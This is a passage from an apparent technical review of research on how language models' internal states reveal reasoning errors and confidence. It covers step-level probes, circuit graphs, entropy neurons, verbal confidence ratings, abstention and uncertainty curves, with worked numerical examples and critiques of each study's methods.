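The study measures success by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the method flags. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the proportion of wrong steps, so 0.5 can be excellent if errors are rare. The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode turned off.

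| Step checker | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Average token-probability score (MaxProb) | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Best process reward model (7 billion parameters) | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, labels from Qwen3-8B itself | 0.50 | 0.67 |

ReProbe was slightly behind the best process reward model on mathematics but ahead of it on the other tasks, even though it was trained only on mathematics. The two also seem to use different information, since a simple combination of ReProbe's attention-and-logit version with one process reward model scored 0.61 on MATH, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 separately.

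ReProbe's advantage was less consistent in long reasoning mode, where the researchers treated every sentence as a step. For Qwen3-32B, its overall PR-AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.61 for the best process reward model. On GSM8K, the scores were 0.54 and 0.93.

Better step scores should also help a system choose between chains, for example by generating several and keeping the one whose lowest step score is highest. For Qwen3-8B without long reasoning, ReProbe raised average accuracy from 59.8 per cent for a single attempt to as much as 62.8 per cent, while the best process reward models reached 61.5. In long reasoning mode with Qwen3-1.7B, however, ReProbe reached 60.6 per cent, no better than MaxProb, which needs no training, and one process reward model reached 63.0.

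### Reading the structure of a computation

Probes use only the network's states, whereas Circuit-based Reasoning Verification is meant to also capture how one state leads to the next. Zhao and colleagues replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using only a few active features at a time. For each reasoning step, they then traced which input tokens and features contributed to the model's output, producing a graph whose connections show how strongly one component influenced another.

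The researchers kept the parts of the graph that accounted for most of the influence, for example 80 per cent, and described them with a list of numbers, including how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in and how densely they connect. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was right. The next table compares its AUROC with that of the best of ten simpler methods.

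| Task | Graph-based method | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Boolean (true/false) expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 |

In each case the best simpler method used only the model's output logits. Ordinary probes on the step's average hidden state were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. This is surprisingly low, given how well Sun and colleagues' probes detected errors in addition steps. Sun and colleagues used a different model and different data, but they also read the hidden state at the equals sign. Averaging over a whole step may weaken such a signal, so a probe at a better-chosen position could have been a stronger baseline.

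A high AUROC is also not enough when errors are rare. In the Boolean task, 0.2 per cent of the steps were wrong. To catch 95 per cent of the errors, the method also had to flag 79 per cent of the correct steps. Among 100,000 steps, it would find 190 of the 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms.

The learned patterns were mostly specific to one task. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on Boolean expressions scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. Within the arithmetic task, the shape of the graph mattered least. Removing the classifier inputs that describe connections lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, and removing those that describe how active and influential individual features are lowered it to 0.88.

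Unlike a probe, the graph lets researchers trace a warning back to particular features. In one example, a model evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) computed 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. When Zhao and colleagues set an unusually active feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer. They repaired another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that the chosen features influenced the next operation, but not how often such repairs succeed. The researchers think the method requires too much computation for routine checking and present it as a tool for studying failures.

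### Finding the step where a chain fails

Judging a whole chain, judging a single step and locating the first error are different tasks. A chain can contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer if the model corrects itself. A method that judges single steps fairly well may still be poor at finding the first wrong one, because every earlier step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5 per cent of right ones. If the first error is at step 15 and the checker's mistakes are independent, it has a 49 per cent chance of getting through the first 14 steps without a false alarm. Multiplying this by its 80 per cent chance of catching the error gives a 39 per cent chance that its first alarm is at the right step.

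Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied a closely related target, the step after which the model can no longer recover. This need not be the first error, since the model may still notice and repair an early slip. To find it, they cut each wrong chain at many points and had the model continue from each cut several times. The share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the right answer is an estimate of the chance of success from that point, $V_t$. The best chance still ahead in the chain is

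$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

and the failing step is the first one at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. For example, suppose that the numbers of successes out of eight, starting from the bare problem, are 5, 4, 0, 3, 0 and 0. The first zero comes after step 2, but the chain recovers at step 3, so the failing step is step 4.

This procedure sorts wrong chains into three types. In the first, the problem is beyond the model from the start. In the second, the chain becomes unrecoverable partway through. In the third, which the researchers call near misses, the chain remains recoverable up to the last tested point but still ends wrongly. They applied the procedure to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 144,000 chains from each model on hard mathematics problems.

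The first probe was trained to judge whole chains. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly above that of a classifier that used only features of the text. The 8B probe missed a failure when it gave a score of at least 0.5 at the end of a wrong chain. This happened in 47 per cent of near misses, 81 per cent of chains that had become unrecoverable partway through, and 80 per cent of chains on problems beyond the model. A high score from this probe therefore did little to rule out the failures that another continuation would not fix.

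A probe with a different training design reversed part of this pattern. It took the same hidden states as input, but its training labels for wrong chains were the success rates of the rollouts. The first 8B probe scored a randomly chosen unrecoverable chain above a randomly chosen near miss 76 per cent of the time, while the second did so 40 per cent of the time. The designs differed in several ways, so the change of labels may not be the only cause, but the result shows that a probe's ranking of failures depends on its training design as well as on the hidden states.

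To locate the failing step, the researchers trained another probe on complete chains from the 4B model, with the failing steps as labels. They compared it with a rule that uses only the length of the chain. Failures tend to come late, so the rule always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. For example, a fraction of 0.75 gives step 15 of a 21-step chain.

The probe came within two steps of the target in 46.3 per cent of cases, and the length rule did so in 46.9 per cent. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging several probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. For the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues tested a probe that estimates the chance of success at each step. It scored at most 43 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the length rule.

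Noisy labels may explain part of the difficulty. The researchers estimated each chance of success from 4 to 16 rollouts and tested only about 60 per cent of the steps, so even a perfect predictor might miss many of the recorded positions. The inputs were also flawed, because for about half of the chains the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels matter more than this flaw. The small gain from averaging suggests that the hidden states contain some information about where a chain fails.

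## Where does a model hold its confidence in an answer?

A model's confidence in an answer shows in the probability it gave that answer and in the rating it states when asked. If the rating only repeated the probability, the model would have little basis for objecting to an answer it had just preferred. Three 2026 studies from Google DeepMind suggest that the rating has a partly separate source. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, some of the information behind the rating appears at the first token after the answer, before the model has read any request to judge it. This information predicts very accurately whether the model will accept its own answer, but much less accurately whether the answer is right.

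### First-order and second-order confidence

First-order confidence is the strength of the signal that produced an answer. Suppose a model is asked what a hare's nest is called, and the correct answer is "form". The model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "burrow", 0.35 to "form" and 0.2 to everything else. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable token, it writes "burrow" with a first-order confidence of 0.45.

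A weak first-order signal can still warn of an error, since an answer with a probability of 0.45 is more likely to be wrong than right. But the signal can't identify "form" as a better answer than "burrow", because the model chose "burrow" for having the highest probability. A system with only this signal might detect that its answer is probably wrong but would still give the same answer again.

Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer. Once "burrow" is in the text, the model processes it together with the question and may detect that the two fit badly. This can lead the model to replace the answer it chose. The evaluation can also count against a correct answer.

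The contrast is clearest for answers of one token. For longer answers, greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely answer overall. If the first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.3. An alternative whose first token has a probability of 0.4 and whose continuation is certain has a probability of 0.4. A model could then improve on its first answer by comparing the probabilities of whole answers, without any second-order evaluation.

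### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how a network adjusts its own confidence, in this case first-order confidence. It explained what "entropy neurons" do. Researchers had already noticed these few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 models because they had unusually large output weights but seemed to have almost no effect on any token's logit.

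The unembedding matrix maps a small set of directions in the final hidden state to almost zero. Entropy neurons write mainly in those directions, so their output makes the hidden state longer without directly favouring any token. LayerNorm then rescales the state to a standard size. Because the part in those directions has grown, the rescaling shrinks the part that determines the logits. The logits move closer together and the probabilities become more even, but the order of the tokens barely changes.

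As a simplified example, suppose LayerNorm only divides the state by its length. The state starts as (4, 3, 0). The unembedding then multiplies the first two numbers of the divided state by 10 to give the logits of two tokens, and ignores the third. The length is 5, so the logits are 8 and 6, and the first token gets a probability of 0.88. If an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third number before the division, the length becomes 13. The logits fall to 3.1 and 2.3, and the first token's probability drops to 0.68.

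To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found similar neurons in other model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

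Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. When GPT-2 Small processed a 100-token passage twice, it predicted the second copy with high confidence, and the activity of several of these neurons changed. Limiting one of them to its earlier average activity reduced the entropy of the next-token predictions by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, this neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but reduced the penalty when the model was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues traced part of its activity on repeated text to attention heads that detect repetition. This mechanism can lower a network's confidence without changing its top-ranked token, but it does not evaluate a finished answer.

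### Does the model work out its confidence when asked?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two explanations of verbal confidence. In the just-in-time account, the model computes its confidence from the question and answer when it processes the request for a rating. In the cached retrieval account, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result and retrieves it later.

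The main prompt showed Gemma a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by a line break. It then asked for one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with no explanation. The model's state at the line break can't reflect a request that comes after it, so any confidence represented there must have formed before the model read the request. The ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71.

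The researchers first steered the model with a difference-of-means direction, computed from 25 answers with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest. They used only correct answers so that the direction would not simply reflect whether an answer was correct. Adding the direction at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, where the model produces its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

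The patching experiment replaced the tokens of the answer with averages over other answers. This removed the information about what the answer was, and the model's ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original layer 25 state at the line break recovered 24 per cent of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. A full recovery was unlikely because the damaged answer was still affecting the rest of the network, but much of the information about confidence may also reach the rating by other routes.

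The state at the line break seems to carry something like confidence, in addition to any information about the answer itself. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break states between questions, with swaps between questions with similar ratings as the control. States from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and states from high-confidence questions raised the ratings of low-confidence ones. The upward shift is hard to explain if the state contains only the answer, because later layers would then have to evaluate that answer from scratch, and an answer from an unrelated question should look wrong however confident the model had been about it.

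Finally, the researchers blocked attention between positions to trace the route that confidence information takes. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, no more than a control. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21 per cent, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20 per cent, but in earlier layers, 22 to 28. This order suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

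With the longer prompt, stopping the colon from attending directly to the line break had no effect, probably because more than a hundred tokens between them could pass the information on. When no later token could attend to the line break, 20 per cent of the ratings changed. When no later token could attend to the answer's last token, 50 per cent changed, but letting only the line break attend to it reduced this to 20 per cent. The line break can therefore carry much of the information about confidence, but it does not seem to be the only store, because most ratings stayed the same when later tokens could not attend to it.

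### What does the stored signal contain?

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stored confidence is second-order. Six summaries of the log probabilities of each answer's tokens, including the average, the lowest and the first, together explained 10 per cent of the variance in the confidence ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38 per cent. Interventions at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first token, did not change the ratings.

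There is good evidence that the model's confidence rating has a source separate from its log probabilities, but the rating predicted correctness slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log probability. Log probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, for example between "USA" and "United States", so some of what they miss could be ordinary certainty about the meaning of the answer.

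It is also unclear whether the model evaluates its answers automatically. The prompt opened by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which might lead the model to check that answer even though the opening doesn't mention confidence. The experiments show that the model evaluates the answer before the request for a rating, but not that it does so whenever it answers a question.

The main results held for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They held only partly for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping the line-break state changed its ratings, but replacing that state with an average had no more effect than the control. Probes could also predict the rating from the chain of thought, more accurately towards its end, so the model probably had other copies of this information to use.

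### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

A confidence signal matters more if it affects what the model does next. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, the decision not to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled it to match actual accuracy, and separately asked the models for a verbal confidence rating.

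In the second phase, the models could choose a fifth option, which meant abstaining. The prompt encouraged caution, warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question or the question's wording and topic did. With difficulty held at its average, the fitted rule is roughly

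$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right), \qquad T \approx 0.77,\quad \tau \approx 0.20$$

where $C$ is confidence, $T$ is the point at which the model abstains half the time, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. At a confidence of 0.57, the rule gives a 73 per cent chance of abstaining, and even at 0.97 the chance is 27 per cent. GPT-4o therefore had no sharp cut-off, and the threshold of 77 per cent may apply only to this cautious prompt.

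In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma towards lower or higher confidence. Its abstention rate was 28.2 per cent without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed 67 per cent of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26 per cent to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

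This phase provides the causal evidence in the paper's title, but the steering direction did not isolate confidence. The researchers built it from the margin between the model's best answer and option 5, the option to abstain. In the high group, the best answer had an average confidence of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12, while in the low group the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for option 5. The analysis has a similar problem, because its measure of shifting confidence includes the probability of option 5. The model abstains when that option has the highest probability, so the measure nearly restates the outcome. A direction built from the first phase, when the model had no option to abstain, would be a cleaner test.

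In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o responded to both the threshold and its own confidence, but it did not follow the instruction exactly. When it was 80 per cent confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46 per cent. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

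Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence and answer probabilities each predicted abstention in all four models, even after they accounted for the other measure. Verbal confidence predicted correctness less well, so a signal can influence behaviour without being especially accurate. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the answer contained information about both measures. After accounting for both, the researchers found no further information about correctness in that state that helped predict abstention. The model's decision whether to abstain seems to depend on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

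The signal is in a different place than in the trivia experiments, where steering just before the answer did not affect the rating. Here the model has already read the candidate answers by that point, so it can evaluate them before it chooses. Abstaining is also one of the options, so steering at that point directly affects the choice.

### Does the signal after the answer detect errors?

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) returned to the line break after the answer and asked whether the hidden state there also predicts when the model will detect an error. They compared second-order confidence to recognition in human memory, since people who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

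In the experiment, Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It was then given each question with its own answer and replied "Y" or "N" to indicate whether the answer was correct. Finally, it was given its verdict and answered again. The answers and verdicts involved no chain of thought, so the model had no written steps to review, and greedy decoding ensured that changed answers were not due to random sampling.

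Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. The answers it rejected were usually wrong. Used to detect errors, these verdicts have an AUROC of only 0.65. Accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent for the first answers to 79.2 per cent for the second.

The model was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't written. On a subset of the questions, it accepted 59 per cent of its own wrong answers, 31 per cent of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o and 2 per cent of unrelated ones. All of them were labelled "the candidate's answer", so labelling does not explain the difference. A model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most convincing, so they are the hardest test of whether it can recognise errors.

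The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the line break, before the model had read the instruction to verify. The table compares the layer-30 probe's AUROC with that of the best combination of behavioural measures, such as log probability and verbal confidence.

| What the score predicts | Behavioural measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
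| The model's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a revised wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The figures 0.986 and 0.908 measure how well each method predicts the model's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is correct. Gemma accepted 68 per cent of its mistakes, and a probe that predicted every verdict perfectly would predict those acceptances too. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. So the model's judgement is largely settled before anyone asks for it, but this doesn't show that the model has detected whether the answer is true.

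Among wrong answers, the log probabilities barely predicted which ones the model would reject, while its verbal confidence predicted this with an AUROC of about 0.7. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence against a first-order account. The result does show that the verdict depends on more than the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. But the model gives both its confidence rating and its verdict when asked about the same answer, so either a shared bias or shared insight could explain why they agree.

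### Can the model tell which errors it can correct?

Rejecting an answer and finding a better one are separate abilities. Gemma changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 per cent of those it had accepted. The new answer was right only about a third of the time, whether it had rejected or accepted the original. The probe predicted which of the 856 revised answers were right with an AUROC of 0.614, which is statistically better than chance but weak. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.679.

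The researchers interpret the signal as reflecting whether the model has the knowledge to correct its mistake, but it could also reflect how well the model knows the topic in general. To test this, they used 20 sampled answers to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer each question. Adding the probe to this estimate still raised the AUROC for predicting whether the second answer was correct, from 0.915 to 0.934. These figures are far above those for the 856 revised mistakes, so the test must cover a broader and easier set of answers. It therefore doesn't rule out general knowledge of the topic as the explanation for the 0.614.

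The probe did better on wrong answers written by GPT-4o, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly at the start, so it often only had to return to its original answer. Correcting its own mistake is harder because returning to its original answer would repeat the mistake.

Patching confirmed that the state at the line break can affect the verdict. Sensitivity to errors was measured with d′, which is zero when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break state in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the state at the next token had no effect, although probes could predict the verdict from that position too.

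Averaging away the line-break state alone, however, made almost no difference in any layer. Averaging away the state at the answer's last token lowered d′ to 0.82 in layer 27, and averaging away both lowered it to 0.31. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern for components that can replace each other. The line break is enough to restore most of the model's error detection, but error detection doesn't depend on it as long as the answer's last token is intact. That token also contains part of the answer, so it is difficult to separate the model's evaluation from the answer it is evaluating.

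### Do answering and uncertainty share the same components?

*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found considerable overlap between the parts of a network that produce an answer and the parts that indicate whether the model is likely to answer correctly. A partly separate evaluation after the answer therefore doesn't imply a separate system for uncertainty. The study covered eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mainly on factual questions. For each model, it trained a probe on the last layer's state at the end of the question, before any answer, to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that would be right.

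They then removed the subject of a question, such as a person's name, and restored hidden states one location at a time. If the two abilities share components, a restoration that brings the probability of the correct answer halfway back should also bring the probe's score halfway back. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the recovered answer probabilities. Switching off whole attention or MLP layers gave weaker but mostly significant agreement.

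Some overlap was likely from the start, because the probe reads the same final state from which the model begins its answer, so damage to anything that feeds this state can affect both the probe's reading and the answer. The researchers also left out questions on which the model gave the correct answer almost no probability, because restoration could not reveal what contributes to a correct answer in those cases. These include the confident mistakes for which a separate evaluation would be most useful. Their finding is compatible with the Gemma experiments because it concerns the model's expectation before it answers, not its judgement afterwards.

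### Do uncertainty and correctness use the same features?

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for a finer separation between uncertainty and correctness. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty as the entropy over the four options. They kept the quarters of questions with the lowest and highest entropy and split each into right and wrong answers.

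This design varies one property while keeping the other the same. A feature that is more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers is associated with uncertainty. A feature that is more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers is associated with incorrectness. Some features meet both conditions. The researchers then switched features off, and the table gives the results for Llama.

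| Associated with | Features found | Effect of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | One feature alone lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, though many others did little harm |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Average change in accuracy of −0.03 points, tested one at a time |
| Both | 102 | Switching off 55 selected features raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut entropy by 75 per cent |

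Features chosen at random under the same rules changed almost nothing. Gemma showed the same pattern with a smaller gain in accuracy. The researchers conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model, and that the features associated with both of them harm its output.

The second conclusion is doubtful. After the intervention, Llama's average entropy was 0.205, which means it gave its preferred option a probability of at least 81 per cent on average, but it was right only 63 per cent of the time. Removing the features made the model slightly more accurate but much too confident, so they may have represented doubt that was often justified. The researchers had also selected the 55 features partly because switching each one off reduced entropy, so some reduction was to be expected.

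The separation also depends on the entropy cutoff the researchers chose. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of using the two extremes, only 7.5 per cent of Llama's incorrectness-only features stayed in that group. Most of the others became associated with uncertainty as well. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the original associations are probably chance.

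In multiple-choice tests, Patel and colleagues found that the internal features best at predicting correctness were associated with both uncertainty and incorrectness. Three of them, from a layer just past the middle of Llama, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, while features associated only with incorrectness stayed near chance. The entropy of the model's output did slightly better, at 0.805, so they found no internal sign of error more informative than the uncertainty visible in the output.

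Llama did not make full use of that uncertainty when it could abstain. Given "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose this for 9 per cent of the questions and answered 63.7 per cent of the rest correctly. When a classifier used the three features to withhold 10 per cent of the answers, 66.0 per cent of the remaining answers were correct. Withholding 47 per cent raised this to 81.3 per cent.

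## How does uncertainty change over a chain of reasoning?

For a short answer, researchers can look for the model's confidence in one place, at or just after the answer. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and uncertainty can rise and fall along the way. Researchers have tracked it across layers at a single token and across tokens through the text. These measurements predict moderately well whether a chain will end in the right answer. But some of them change meaning once the model has written its conclusion, because the final answer is then easy to predict whether or not it is right.

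### Agreement between layers

In 2024, Xie and colleagues estimated confidence at the answer token by comparing the network's layers. They applied the logit lens to every layer, took the answer that each layer favoured, and counted how many layers matched the last one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \arg\max_y\, \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)_y, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

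The term in the sum is 1 when layer $\ell$ matches the final layer and 0 otherwise. If a 32-layer model answers "True" and 24 of its 31 earlier layers also favour "True", the agreement is 0.77.

Xie and colleagues tested four Llama-2 and Mistral models on true-or-false questions about short passages, coin flips and logic. Agreement between layers was lower on average for wrong answers than for correct ones. Writing a chain of thought also lowered agreement, even though it improved accuracy. They suggest that the late layers don't use all the information gathered in the middle layers. The middle layers attended most to the question and the reasoning steps, while MLPs in the late layers had the most influence on the final answer.

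They then sampled 40 chains per question and weighted each chain's vote by its agreement. The paper reports gains of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points over a single greedy answer, but the weighting added only 0.6 to 1.7 points over an ordinary majority vote. When the prompt split each problem into smaller ones, the gain was 0.1 to 1.2 points, and a simpler weight, the gap between the two highest answer probabilities, did better for three of the four models.

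The simple count gives a mismatch in layer 3 the same weight as one in layer 30. Xie and colleagues improved on it by learning a weight for each layer. Weights learned on one logic dataset worked about as well on the other datasets as weights tuned for each. Later methods still compare layers but without a vote. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* uses eleven geometric features of the path that MLP updates trace through the network, such as whether a layer's update reinforces or contradicts what came before. A small linear probe on these features was better than the model's highest output probability for choosing which answers to withhold.

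### Uncertainty from token to token

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat uncertainty as a curve over the chain. At every token they compute three measures. Distributional uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Committal uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to capture how poorly the training data support a prediction, and they approximate it by the squared length of a gradient:

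$$U_E \approx \|\nabla_\theta\, p\|^2$$

This is large when a small change in the model's parameters $\theta$ would change the probability a lot.

Entropy and committal uncertainty can disagree. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and 49,999 others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 1.07 bits. Two tokens at 0.5 each give almost the same entropy, 1 bit. But the committal uncertainty is 0.05 in the first case and 0.25, its maximum, in the second.

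The researchers compute each measure for the next token and again for the answer the model eventually gives, giving six curves per chain. They summarise each curve with five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fits. A classifier then uses these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer is right.

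Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, a logistic regression classifier had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, its AUROC was 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.52 to 0.67 for the other four models. Self-Certainty, an untrained score that measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.73 on GSM8K, where it did as well as the classifier for Qwen 3.

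Grünefeld and colleagues also report an improvement over Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, from 0.70 to 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The two numbers measure different things, because the first is for classifying single steps and the second is for classifying whole chains.

Most uncertainty curves were higher throughout for wrong chains and fell less steeply. The main exception was epistemic uncertainty about the final answer, which was lower when that answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model takes poorly supported steps to a wrong answer that is close to what it saw in training. Correct chains had straighter curves for Llama 3.1, but wrong chains did for the reasoning models. The paper is inconsistent about the slope, linking a steeper fall to wrong chains in its discussion but to correct ones in its abstract and detailed analysis. The detailed analysis is more reliable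 because it examines each measure separately.

It is unclear how much the shape of the curve helps the classifier beyond what its height provides. The researchers note that slope and straightness account for a growing share of the classifier's weights as the chain gets longer, but such shares are unreliable when features are correlated. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only the three averages would settle this. The slope may also partly reflect length. If entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.2 over 200 tokens, the slope is −0.004 bits per token, but over 400 tokens it is −0.002. Wrong chains tend to be longer, so they could have shallower slopes even if uncertainty fell by the same amount.

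The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.80 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens, but those tokens may cover most of a short solution to a school math problem.

Peaks in an uncertainty curve are harder to interpret, because the highest ones do not always mark errors. In one example, Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely one dice result was than another. It calculated both probabilities correctly (50 and 25 per cent) but gave their ratio (200 per cent) instead of the expected difference (25 percentage points). Uncertainty rose to 2.4 times its surrounding level where the model chose the ratio, but the largest peaks were at the start of the chain and at the heading "Final Answer". Several earlier peaks had no obvious connection to the mistake.

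### A subspace built from words of doubt

An entropy curve shows where a model is uncertain but not what about. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, built a set of directions in the hidden states that is meant to separate four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. The construction needs no examples of right and wrong answers:

1. The researchers took published lists of 61 words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "contradictory", and 348 that express certainty, such as "unquestionably". A separate language model sorted them into the four categories.
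2. They converted each word into a direction in a middle layer using the J-lens. This method averages, over many ordinary texts, how a small change in a hidden state affects the states in the final layer, and so estimates which direction makes the model more likely to produce the word.
3. In each category, they subtracted the average direction of the certainty words from the average direction of the doubt words.
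4. They adjusted the four resulting directions to be at right angles to each other. Together these form the columns of a matrix $U$.

To read a token, they project its hidden state onto the four directions, rescale the result to length 1, and turn the four numbers into positive scores:

$$\alpha_t = U^\top \frac{h_t}{\|h_t\|}, \qquad s_t = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,2\alpha_t/\|\alpha_t\|}\right)$$

Each token's four scores, divided by their sum, give its position inside a tetrahedron with one category at each corner, so a chain of thought traces a path through it. In one example, Qwen3.5 was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The path was near "missing information" while the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and it moved towards "conflicting evidence" where the answer contrasted Hamlet's love with his cruelty.

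The shares show the mix of categories but not the amount of uncertainty. If all four rescaled coordinates are 0.5 for one token and −0.5 for another, each score is 1.31 for the first and 0.31 for the second, but every share is 25 per cent for both. Both tokens therefore sit at the centre of the tetrahedron, although the first leans towards doubt in every category and the second towards certainty. The length of $s_t$ differs between them, at 2.63 and 0.63. But this length does not reflect how strongly the hidden state points into the subspace, because the rescaling removes the difference between a weak projection and a strong one.

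Braun and colleagues checked the categories with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. In one pair, the first prompt has a ledger that gives an opening balance of 4,200 pounds and an audited statement that gives 3,900, while in the second prompt both give 4,200. Across twelve such pairs, the average difference in Qwen3.5's hidden states decoded to words like "controversial" and "contentious", which do not appear in the prompts. The hidden states evidently reflect this kind of inconsistency, though the model could detect it just by comparing the two written numbers.

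### Comparing U-Space with trained probes

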